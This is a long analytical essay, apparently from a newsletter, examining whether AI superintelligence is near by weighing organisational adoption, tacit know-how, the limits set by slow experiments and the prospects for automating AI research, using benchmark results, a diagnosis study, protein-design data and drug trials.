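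Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised and trained their workers, changes that a better motor wouldn't have sped up much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also stress reliability, which is missing from Wang's list. They describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but when researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The tool had learned to use existing antibiotic prescriptions as one sign of sepsis, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

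Reliability and organisational change depend on each other. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to process an invoice, so 100 invoices take ten hours. An agent gets 95% of them right, but nobody knows which five are wrong, so the clerk checks all 100 at two minutes each and redoes five. That takes 3 hours and 50 minutes. An agent that gets 99% right saves only another 24 minutes, because the clerk still checks everything. To save the remaining three hours or more, the company has to stop checking, and that requires someone to accept responsibility for the one invoice in 100 that the agent still gets wrong.

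Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They checked, for example, whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task and whether it copes with a change of wording. The paper came out in February, before this year's strongest models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

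This argument has limited force against Wang because it concerns how soon organisations will use AI, while his claim, on the most natural reading, is about AI surpassing people's abilities. But if he expects agents to acquire know-how by working inside companies, slow adoption would also delay superintelligence.

### Agents that build their own plumbing

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an agent can do some of the work of fitting itself in, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. ARC Prize saw a small version of this when it put GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. Astra wrote tools that nobody had supplied. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, one that modelled the moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened.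 For longer games, it wrote small software libraries.

More capable agents may also need less special plumbing. If an agent can use a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, it can work in software designed for people, and a company doesn't have to build a connection to each of its old programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra's score is only modestly higher, but it took about half the time to do the same kind of work.

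If this continues, plumbing problems will be solved faster than they were for earlier technologies, because models became more capable. That would support Wang's forecast but weaken his diagnosis that intelligence is no longer the bottleneck, since more intelligence would still be one of the best ways to remove the obstacles he contrasts with it.

But an agent can build only the plumbing that its owner allows. Astra could write a patrol solver because ARC Prize had given it a sandbox, an isolated space where its programs could do no damage. A bank won't let an agent grant itself permission to move money, however good its code is. New companies can avoid some of this by designing their work around agents from the start, much as new factories could be planned around electric motors. Competition from them may push older firms to follow.

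How much access a company gives its agents will depend partly on how they behave. A manager who has seen an agent mistake its own faulty setup for a discovery has good reason to keep it away from customer records. If the agent then fails at its next task because it lacks access, anyone counting failures would attribute this one to plumbing, even though the agent's earlier mistake led to the restriction.

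## Can models acquire expert know-how that is not written down?

An agent with every file and permission it needs may still lack the judgement of someone who has done the job for years. In "The Tacit Dimension" (1966), Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words.

One of Polanyi's examples is recognizing a face. You can pick out a friend in a crowd of thousands, but a description such as "brown eyes, straight nose, round chin" fits far too many people. Polanyi pointed out that the police had partly solved this problem by showing witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features and asking them to choose the ones that matched. This produced a fair likeness from people who could never have described the face. But the witnesses still had to match the pictures to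 their memory, and they couldn't say how they did it.

Computers later learned to recognise faces, although nobody had put that skill into words. Developers trained them on huge numbers of labelled photographs, in which they found the patterns. A machine can therefore learn know-how that experts can't describe, as long as the experts can show it in enough examples. Turing Post mentions know-how that is harder to show, such as a surgeon's manual skill, an editor's ear for a false sentence and a scientist's suspicion of a result that looks too clean. Nobody has a million labelled examples of these. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own blank results for a discovery, an error that a scientist's suspicion might have prevented.

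### Four ways to teach a model

The most direct way to teach models this know-how is to pay experts for training data, as Scale's customers do. Asking experts to pick the better of two answers works a bit like the police method, because an editor may reliably prefer one headline without being able to say why. The main cost is the experts' time. If a tax lawyer needs two hours per example and charges $150 an hour, 10,000 examples cost $3 million, and that covers only one profession. An example also leaves out the bad answers the expert avoided. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best model passes 10.8% of attempts at professional tax assignments, which suggests that models still have plenty to learn. But Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits from low scores.

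Developers can also build simulated workplaces in which a model practises through reinforcement learning. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that builds these environments. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week on each, to fix one failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, fixing 5,000 failures would take roughly 100 engineer-years. A company that spends over $100 billion a year on infrastructure could easily afford this, so cost alone is unlikely to prevent it.

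Scoring is the harder part, because an engineer who doesn't know what good work looks like in a field can't write a program that rewards it. Reed notes that even in coding, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench fixes that automatic graders accept.

Models may soon build many of these environments themselves. A Turing Post round-up of one week's research includes AgentMercury, which generates simulated businesses with their own tools and rules, and SPADE, in which one model both designs the practice worlds and learns in them. But a model that generates a haulage firm can include only what it has learned about such firms. If none of the text it learned from mentions that drivers hand in their paperwork late before a holiday, the simulated drivers probably won't do so.

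Records of real use can contain that sort of detail. When people work with an agent, the developer may be able to see what they asked for, what they corrected and whether they kept the result. Reed suggests that a developer could also hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors while they do their jobs. But customers have to agree to share their records, and those who realise what the records are worth may charge for them or refuse. The records also show what people did but seldom why, and never what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a customer who was refused credit would have paid.

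Finally, an agent could carry what it learns from one task to the next. The easy way is to save notes. SkillForge, another system in Turing Post's round-up, gives a coding agent practice problems from a particular project and turns its successful repairs into reusable skills. But written notes can hold only what the agent can put into words, which is the limit Polanyi described.

Adjusting the model's weights as it works could store the rest. The developer would then have to keep one customer's secrets out of the model that other customers use, perhaps by maintaining a separate version for each customer. New training can also damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

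### Research projects with less and less help

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents depend on written procedures. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building 60 research projects in 11 sciences, from astronomy to robotics. In each project, the agent gets data and a goal, and must carry out the research in code and submit results that a program can score.

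The researchers tested the agents on each project with four different levels of help, keeping the data and scoring the same. In one project, the agent sees how a two-dimensional pattern changes over time and must predict how it will look later.

- **Full procedure:** the instructions give the equation behind the pattern and explain step by step how to solve it.
- **Method only:** they describe the type of equation and suggest suitable numerical methods.
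- **Goal and data:** the agent has to work out the equation and the method for itself.
- **Goal and data with distractions:** the agent also gets descriptions of unrelated equations, misleading hints, and chatter about sports and meetings.

The table gives scores out of 100 for three set-ups with OpenAI models and one with an Anthropic model, along with the mean score for all 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

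| Model | Full procedure | Method only | Goal and data | With distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 57.6 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, very high effort | 62.8 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| Mean of all 18 | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |

The mean score fell by almost 22 points when the agents lost the procedure, but by only another 2.5 when they also lost the method. The distractions made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty is turning a method into a complete procedure, not choosing the method.

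Naming the method didn't reduce token use either. Agents given only the method used 59% more tokens than agents given the full procedure, while those given only the goal and data used 25% more. The researchers think a named method can commit an agent to one approach but leave it to reconstruct all the details.

### Know-how or the ability to work it out?

Wang could fairly cite this drop as support, because it comes from something close to the right test of his claim. The agents did much better once somebody told them how to proceed, even though their weights and tools stayed the same.

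But the procedure for the pattern project uses a numerical method that mathematicians published in the 2000s, so the models have probably read about it, although the agents had no external tools to look it up. The full instructions also contain the equation, which the agent otherwise has to infer from the data. That takes a good deal of raw intelligence, so part of the drop reflects a harder reasoning problem. The agents may also have lost some points for reasonable choices that differed from the reference solution.

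The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol help to separate know-how from reasoning, because they show the same model with different amounts of thinking. More thinking can't add to the know-how stored in the weights, yet it raised Sol's score with only the goal and data by almost 11 points to 51.6, slightly above the average agent's score with the full procedure. More thinking also added 9 points when Sol had the procedure. As a result, having the procedure still raised Sol's score by about 20 points at maximum thinking, compared with about 22 points with less thinking.

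The gap narrowed more between GPT-5.5 and the newer Sol. At the same effort and in the same scaffold, the score rose by 5 points with the full procedure and by almost 12 without any method. Sol may be better at working out procedures, or it may have learned more of them in training. The scores don't show which, and they vary enough between runs that we can't be sure the gap narrowed.

Following a procedure and devising one also seem to be separate skills. Claude Opus 5 matched Sol's best score with the full procedure but scored 11 points below Sol without a procedure, although Opus had only one run.

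The results suggest that know-how and intelligence can partly replace each other in this kind of research, and that the models tested in August lacked some of both. They also executed poorly, since even the best scored only 72 when given every step. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) describes a similar weakness on another set of scientific tasks, where an agent often completed 60–70% of the steps without finishing the task.

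ASI-Bench provides less evidence about *unwritten* know-how, because its experts had to write down every procedure they supplied. A better test would have an agent work on ten projects in one field while an expert corrected it, then do an eleventh without help. If it did much better on the eleventh than an equally intelligent agent without that experience, it would have picked up know-how roughly as an apprentice does.

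### Diagnosing patients from text

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in the journal Science whose results look much better for models' expertise. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes a test using 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 emergency department records. A physician or Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, started with a little information about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. One AI program responded to the questions and test orders using the patient's record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one.

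MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the difficult cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference works correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On the emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. Without reference works, physicians scored only 22% on the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Written know-how evidently helps a lot with these cases, which favours models.

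The MAI-DxO scaffold itself contains some know-how. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, explains that the scaffold makes one model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the others' current view. A fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the work.

The article describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's gastric bypass and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy. GPT-5 surely had information about scurvy, but it lacked the habit of going back to the symptoms that its first idea didn't explain. Microsoft could add that habit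 for every case by writing it into the scaffold.

This seems to have helped with a known weakness. In an April study covered by HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026), models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones. Still, MAI-DxO owed its success more to its underlying models than to the scaffold. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the MAI-DxO study's own data show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The physician Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, also credits those models with most of the system's performance.

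The study's most important limitation for the question of unwritten know-how is that every case was already in text. Someone had looked at the patient's gums and decided they were worth mentioning. Noticing that a patient looks ill is a skill much like recognising a face, and the doctors who wrote the records had already used it. A separate Science study from April had the same limitation. Its researchers stress in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

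The published cases may also have been easier because their authors already knew the answer when they wrote them up, which could partly explain why MAI-DxO's lead was 47 points on those cases but 34 on the emergency records. The comparison also put the doctors at a slight disadvantage, because they worked alone and weren't specialists, while hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to the system.

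Still, text can carry some tacit knowledge. An experienced diagnostician may be unable to say how to weigh one symptom against another, but thousands of case reports show how such judgements turned out. A model can learn from those reports much as other programs learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models can't learn from practice as people do, and that no number of case reports can make up for this. In a June 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", he argued that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, study their failures and improve with practice. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one try. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went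 wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became.

Patel still holds this view after the year's breakthroughs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. A new editor might need months of corrections to learn which digressions his audience enjoys and how long a pause should last. Patel couldn't write all that down on the first day, and a model that forgot each correction would never learn it.

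Wang and Patel both say that something other than raw intelligence is missing, but Wang mostly lists things that people could supply from outside, whereas Patel describes an ability that the model itself lacks. If the ability to learn from experience is part of intelligence, as many people would say, then Patel's objection implies that intelligence is still a bottleneck.

One answer is that agents can learn within a task. For example, GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC Prize's puzzle games when it had a working memory. But the rules of a small game fit into that memory far more easily than a year of experience at a company.

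A developer could also pool what thousands of agents learn. If 10,000 companies each shared a month of bookkeeping records, the next model could train on more than 800 years of work. It would learn a lot about bookkeeping in general, but it would still have to learn details specific to each company, such as a haulage firm that bills late.

Patel himself thinks that researchers will find better ways for models to learn, and that such inventions usually spread beyond their first use. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. He expects AI to do much of this research soon.

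The commenter Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is defining what to improve and building the data and environments for it. Patel replied that there are good general measures of learning, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also described a study of pretraining between 2019 and 2026 that he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. In it, better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did, and the data improved mainly because of better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can make both improvements without being experts in law or medicine.

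If that continues, laboratories may not have to collect know-how one profession at a time. But filtering only selects from existing text, and a model that generates synthetic text draws on what it has already learned. Neither seems likely to teach a model what Patel's editor learns from his corrections.

### Practice and the Goodhart Singularity

Reed objects more broadly that neither people nor models get good at most things without practising them. He points out that Claude can write well about strategy in the card game Dominion without playing it very well. The internet is full of advice about Dominion, but that advice is not a record of winning play. Programming is an exception because the code people post online is the work itself. For most other jobs, he argues, training a model on text is like teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

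A natural reply is that future models will need far less data. Reed answers that for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist at all, and learning a hundred times faster from nothing still yields nothing. He asks how good models would be at coding if there had never been an internet, and guesses that it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to get them this far. (He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess too.)

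Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either. An AI system that has never run a restaurant can't tell whether its simulated restaurant rewards the right decisions. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, because customers show what they want only when they're offered a choice. AI researchers working in isolation would therefore improve their models against tests that resemble the real job less and less. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", in which AI's test scores approach superintelligence but its actual abilities don't.

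The diagnosis study counts somewhat against Reed's view. MAI-DxO worked through the cases better than the physicians did, even though models have read a great deal about medicine but never treated a patient. Reed could reply that a written case is a text task, like programming, and that the restaurant is a fairer test. He also wrote in May that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning carries over to skills a model hasn't practised. Since then, Claude Opus 5.5 has made progress on METR's test-design task, which is at least a hint that some judgement carries over.

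People start new jobs without having practised them, so a model might do the same if it could learn quickly enough on arrival. Reed replies that researchers need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method is best. Patel thinks unfamiliar video games and similar tests can serve that purpose. So they disagree largely about whether quick learning in a game predicts quick learning in an office. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better at ARC Prize's games than at Epoch AI's staff work. This seems to count against Patel's measure, but the model had only one attempt at each staff task, so it had no chance to learn the job.

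If Reed is right, Wang correctly identifies know-how and experimentation as what is missing, but "arriving" is too optimistic. Models would acquire know-how only as fast as businesses put them to work and shared the results. Owners of good records would gain a lot of bargaining power. Reed thinks AI companies might respond by taking over whole industries one at a time, since a company doesn't have to ask anyone else for data from a business it runs.

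## How far does the need for experiments slow AI down?

In an October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked what would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful. He imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a remote employee can do through a computer, and runs in millions of copies that each think at least ten times as fast as a person. He therefore took know-how and most of the plumbing for granted, which leaves experimentation as the main limit that his list shares with Wang's.

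| Amodei's limit | Example | Nearest item on Wang's list |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days to grow | Experimentation |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Experimentation |
| Complexity | Small errors in a weather forecast grow until it is useless | None |
| Constraints from people | Drug trials need volunteers and permission | Plumbing, in part |
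| Laws of physics | No signal travels faster than light | None |

The two limits Wang leaves out never go away completely. For example, if small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

Amodei still predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is roughly a tenfold speed-up, far less than Wang's "1000x". He expected the limits to hold AI back a lot at first and less later, as it found quicker ways to get the same information.

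### Faster thinking, same experiments

Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

Suppose a research project takes twelve months, with four months of thinking and eight of experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the thinking to 0.4 months, so the project takes 8.4 months. In the formula, *p* is 1/3 and *s* is 10, which gives a speed-up of 1.43. Even instant thinking would leave eight months of experiments. But if the tenfold faster AI also plans well enough to avoid half of the experiments, the project takes 4.4 months, a speed-up of 2.7.

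The project would have to finish in 1.2 months to reach Amodei's tenfold speed-up. The thinking takes 0.4 months, which leaves 0.8 months for the experiments, a tenth of the time they took before. How much AI speeds up this kind of project therefore depends mostly on how far intelligence can replace experiments.

The example measures how long one project takes. With ten times the equipment, a laboratory could run ten projects at once and finish more projects in a year, but each would still take 8.4 months. Extra equipment can sometimes shorten a single project too. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 15 doses that works, and each test takes a month. If she starts in the middle and halves the range each time, she needs four tests, which take four months. Testing all 15 doses at once takes one month but requires almost four times as many tests. Running tests at the same time works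 only when she can plan them all in advance.

Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, makes a similar point about cost. He cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's estimate that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for just 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending, so the bomb would have cost only 4% less if all the work there had been free. But that work determined how much uranium and plutonium the factories had to make, so a better idea could have saved far more than 4%. Similarly, the four months of thinking in the twelve-month project determine what happens in the other eight, so better thinking could save more than four months.

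### Proteins with a one-in-nine hit rate

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, tests how well a general-purpose model can choose experiments. The model designed minibinders, very small proteins meant to bind to a chosen spot on another protein. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, made 322 of them for five human target proteins and found evidence of binding in 35, or 10.9%.

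A laboratory that needs one working binder can use this rate to decide how many designs to make. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, testing 26 gives a 95% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the laboratory would have to test 299. Better design therefore saves a lot of material and money, but much less time, because a common laboratory plate has 384 wells and a laboratory can test 299 designs on it almost as quickly as 26. Better design saves weeks only if it spares the laboratory another round of experiments.

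The hits were also spread very unevenly across the targets. IL-17A had 18 of the 35, while TrkA had one. If OpenAI divided the designs equally, about 64 per target, the hit rate was 28% for IL-17A and under 2% for TrkA. At that rate, a laboratory interested in TrkA would need to test about 190 designs for the same 95% chance of at least one hit.

GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but one specialised model chose the amino acids and two others picked which candidates to make. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a hit rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two studies used partly different targets, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives no sign that general reasoning now outperforms specialised models at this task.

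The gap was much wider when the models had to predict a protein's full structure from its amino acid sequence alone. Faisal reports that OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised predictor ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. Predictors of this kind can spare biologists many new experiments because they learned from the results of earlier ones, which are collected in the Protein Data Bank. Scientists started this archive in 1971 and have filled it with around 200,000 structures, nearly all determined through laboratory work.

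The results were better when the models started from something that already worked. OpenAI's models redesigned parts of antibodies that were known to bind, and 70% of the new versions in one test and 66% in another still bound. A model probably needs fewer experiments when it stays close to what people have already measured, and more when it designs radically new medicines.

### A drug that will spend about nine years in testing

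Binding to a target is an early step towards a medicine, and OpenAI published no data on whether its proteins are potent or toxic. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is much further along. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company says those two steps took about 18 months and ended in early 2021.

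Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. By then, the drug will have spent around nine years in testing. If the AI had found the target and designed the drug instantly, the whole process would be only about a seventh shorter.

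Insilico Medicine plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China for its phase III trial of Rentosertib, a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, while doctors track the decline in how much air the patient can forcibly breathe out. That decline is gradual and varies between patients, so a short trial could easily miss a real benefit.

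Amodei argued that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The standard sample-size formula supports this: a trial needs about 16(*σ*/*δ*)² patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, where *δ* is the average benefit and *σ* measures how much patients vary. If Insilico splits its patients evenly, each group has 160, enough to detect a benefit of about a third of *σ*. A drug with twice that benefit would need only 40 patients per group, and its benefit might also show up sooner. A more intelligent designer could therefore shorten trials by producing better drugs, without lowering the standard of proof.

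The Covid vaccines show how quickly a new vaccine can be tested and approved. Moderna settled on its design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but the remaining work took eleven months, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The large final trial produced a clear answer within months because the vaccine was highly effective and infections were common. Governments also saved time by paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work.

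Even a better drug has to be tested on many people to reveal rare side effects. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 has only a 15% chance of appearing even once among 160 people. For a 95% chance of seeing it, about 3,000 people have to take the drug. An AI that understood human biology well enough could predict some side effects, but doctors would want to check its predictions before relying on them.

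### More ideas than scientists can test

Drug trials are an extreme case. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked at research more widely in *AI in Science*, surveying 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

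Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week means doing the same work about 1.18 times as fast. That is useful, but far less than a tenfold speed-up. The seven hours may also be an overestimate, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

We would expect a growing backlog if AI speeds up ideas more than tests. Suppose a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month and tests eight. If AI raises hypotheses to fifteen and doesn't change testing, the backlog grows by seven a month instead of two, while the laboratory still gets eight results. Hall also reports, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI is helping researchers less in the laboratory.

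How scientists use AI fits this picture. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who signed up for a research version of ChatGPT are probably more hopeful than most.

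These figures don't prove that AI has enough intelligence and only lacks experiments. Codreanu said in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not be very good at yet. Some laboratory work is slow because cells grow slowly, and some because a person has to do it by hand, using tacit skills that no model or robot has learned. More capable AI could remove the delays caused by manual work.

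### Choosing, automating and simulating experiments

A long list of untested ideas does little harm if the best ones are tested first. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is correct, and a model can discard half of all the hypotheses while keeping nine in ten of the correct ones. The share that are correct then rises from 10% to 18%, so eight tests a month produce 1.4 discoveries on average instead of 0.8, even though the laboratory works no faster. This is close to the halving of experiments in the twelve-month example, and it requires only a fairly rough filter.

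Amodei also thought that scientists often overlook discoveries that are already within reach. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences known as CRISPR in bacteria in 1987, but didn't show until 2012 that the system behind them could be reprogrammed to cut chosen stretches of DNA. They needed many experiments to get there, but perhaps not 25 years' worth. An AI trained on all the published research might have spotted the possibility much sooner. If existing papers contain many such opportunities, AI could bring a burst of progress before the shortage of new experiments starts to slow it down.

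Robots can shorten the delay. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues then argued that it hadn't discovered any new materials, because the automated analysis had mistaken disordered versions of known compounds for new ones. If they are right, the robots worked quickly but the software misidentified what they had made, and better judgement would have helped more than faster robots. The A-Lab's software was much weaker than today's models, so this mistake may be easier to avoid now.

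Automation helps most when people are the slow part, because it can run a furnace all night and prepare the next sample without a break. It doesn't shorten the time a mouse takes to age or the year needed to follow patients in a one-year trial.

Simulation can replace some experiments completely. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and has not conducted one since 1992. Its laboratories now check the weapons with computer models and smaller experiments. They know most of the physics involved, and they can compare the models with decades of test results. Biologists have no equivalent for a whole human body, because they don't know all the relevant mechanisms and couldn't compute them all if they did. Progress on simulated cells could change this, but researchers would have to check those simulations against real cells, probably many times. (Some AI research is unusual in this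 respect, because its experiments already run on computers.)

Mukunda himself gives an example of how much a good idea for an experiment can help. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to fly with $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His plane crashed into the Potomac because designs that had worked in small models failed at full size. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda is right that the story shows intelligence needs feedback. But the wind tunnel let the Wrights get that feedback in minutes, without building a plane for each wing, so the story also shows that clever people can make experiments much quicker and easier.

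### Does each discovery make the next one harder?

Mukunda also argues that intelligence brings diminishing returns. People use it first on the problems with the fastest and clearest feedback, so it helps least with the problems that remain. He quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who said in 1975 that it had become "very difficult now for a first-rate physicist to do second-rate work". He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

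AI could supply a huge number of researchers, which makes the chip figure less discouraging. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the four decades that Bloom and his co-authors studied, so each doubling needed roughly 15% more researchers than the last. If the next doubling took today's researchers two years, and each later one took 15% longer than the one before, the next five would take them about thirteen and a half years. In theory, a hundred times as many researchers could complete all five in seven weeks.

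We shouldn't expect that to happen, mainly because a batch of advanced chips takes about three months to go through a factory. A hundred times as many researchers would finish thinking about all five doublings before they saw the first test chip. Rising difficulty therefore slows progress much less than waiting for physical results does, at least if AI can provide that much extra research.

Mathematics also counts against the argument from difficulty. People had failed for generations to solve its most famous open problems, and AI then solved several of them in one autumn. Mukunda can reply that mathematics has fast feedback and clear answers, and that he expects AI to do well under those conditions. But then his argument rests mostly on the slow feedback in other fields, and the rising difficulty adds little.

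Physics has the same problem with feedback. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists didn't find the particle until 2012, after spending years building a 27-kilometre accelerator. A superintelligent physicist in 1964 might have thought of a cheaper experiment, or shown the government how to build the accelerator sooner, but it probably couldn't have confirmed that the particle existed just by thinking.

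### Can superintelligence be near in every field?

Wang can answer that people have to wait for experiments too, so AI only has to do better under the same delays to surpass the best people in a field. An AI could become the world's best drug designer next year even if patients had to wait ten years for its first drug. Wang's claim is about when AI surpasses human researchers, which the need for experiments delays less than it delays cures.

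That is a good defence, but it makes the claim that superintelligence is "arriving" less exciting. Many people who hear that it is near will expect the cures soon too, and those can't all come soon. Researchers may have to wait twenty years to see whether a treatment prevents dementia in healthy 50-year-olds.

They could shorten the wait by finding an early sign of the disease, such as a protein in the blood, and testing whether the treatment changes it. AI might find such signs by comparing blood samples that hospitals and research projects stored decades ago with records of what later happened to the donors. This is one of the best ways to use intelligence to save time, because the years of waiting to see who develops the disease have already passed.

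It is also risky. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A 1989 trial found that two of the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients who took them died more often than patients on a placebo. The doctors had reasoned sensibly from what they knew, and only the trial showed that they were wrong.

Slow experiments also make it harder for AI to become superhuman. Clinical trials give a model too few results to practise on, so it has to learn medicine mostly from existing records. Those records may be enough, as MAI-DxO's success at diagnosis suggests, but they're less likely to be enough for questions nobody has tested yet.

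If an AI surpassed the best drug designers, it would take years to confirm it. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If the AI's drugs succeeded twice as often, we would need the final results of about 200 of its drugs and 200 designed by people to have an 80% chance of telling the difference from luck. Mathematicians, by contrast, could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release. Superintelligence could be as near in medicine as in mathematics, but for a long time we would have much weaker grounds for believing it.

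## Are models intelligent enough to automate AI research?

Wang thinks models will "clearly" be intelligent enough to take over AI research, and his forecast depends heavily on this. If he is right, automated researchers could work on the obstacles that remain in law, medicine and every other field. Otherwise, people will have to remove those obstacles at human speed.

Wang's argument should apply best to AI research, because an AI company already has most of what an automated researcher would need. The know-how is in the company's code, internal messages and logs of failed experiments, or colleagues know it and can correct the agent the same day. The company can give an agent access to its systems without asking a customer. The experiments run on computers, and small ones finish within hours. In October, 22 researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,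 published a paper on what might happen if AI automated AI research. DeepTech, a Chinese technology outlet, explains that AI research may be automated early largely because most of the work already happens on computers.

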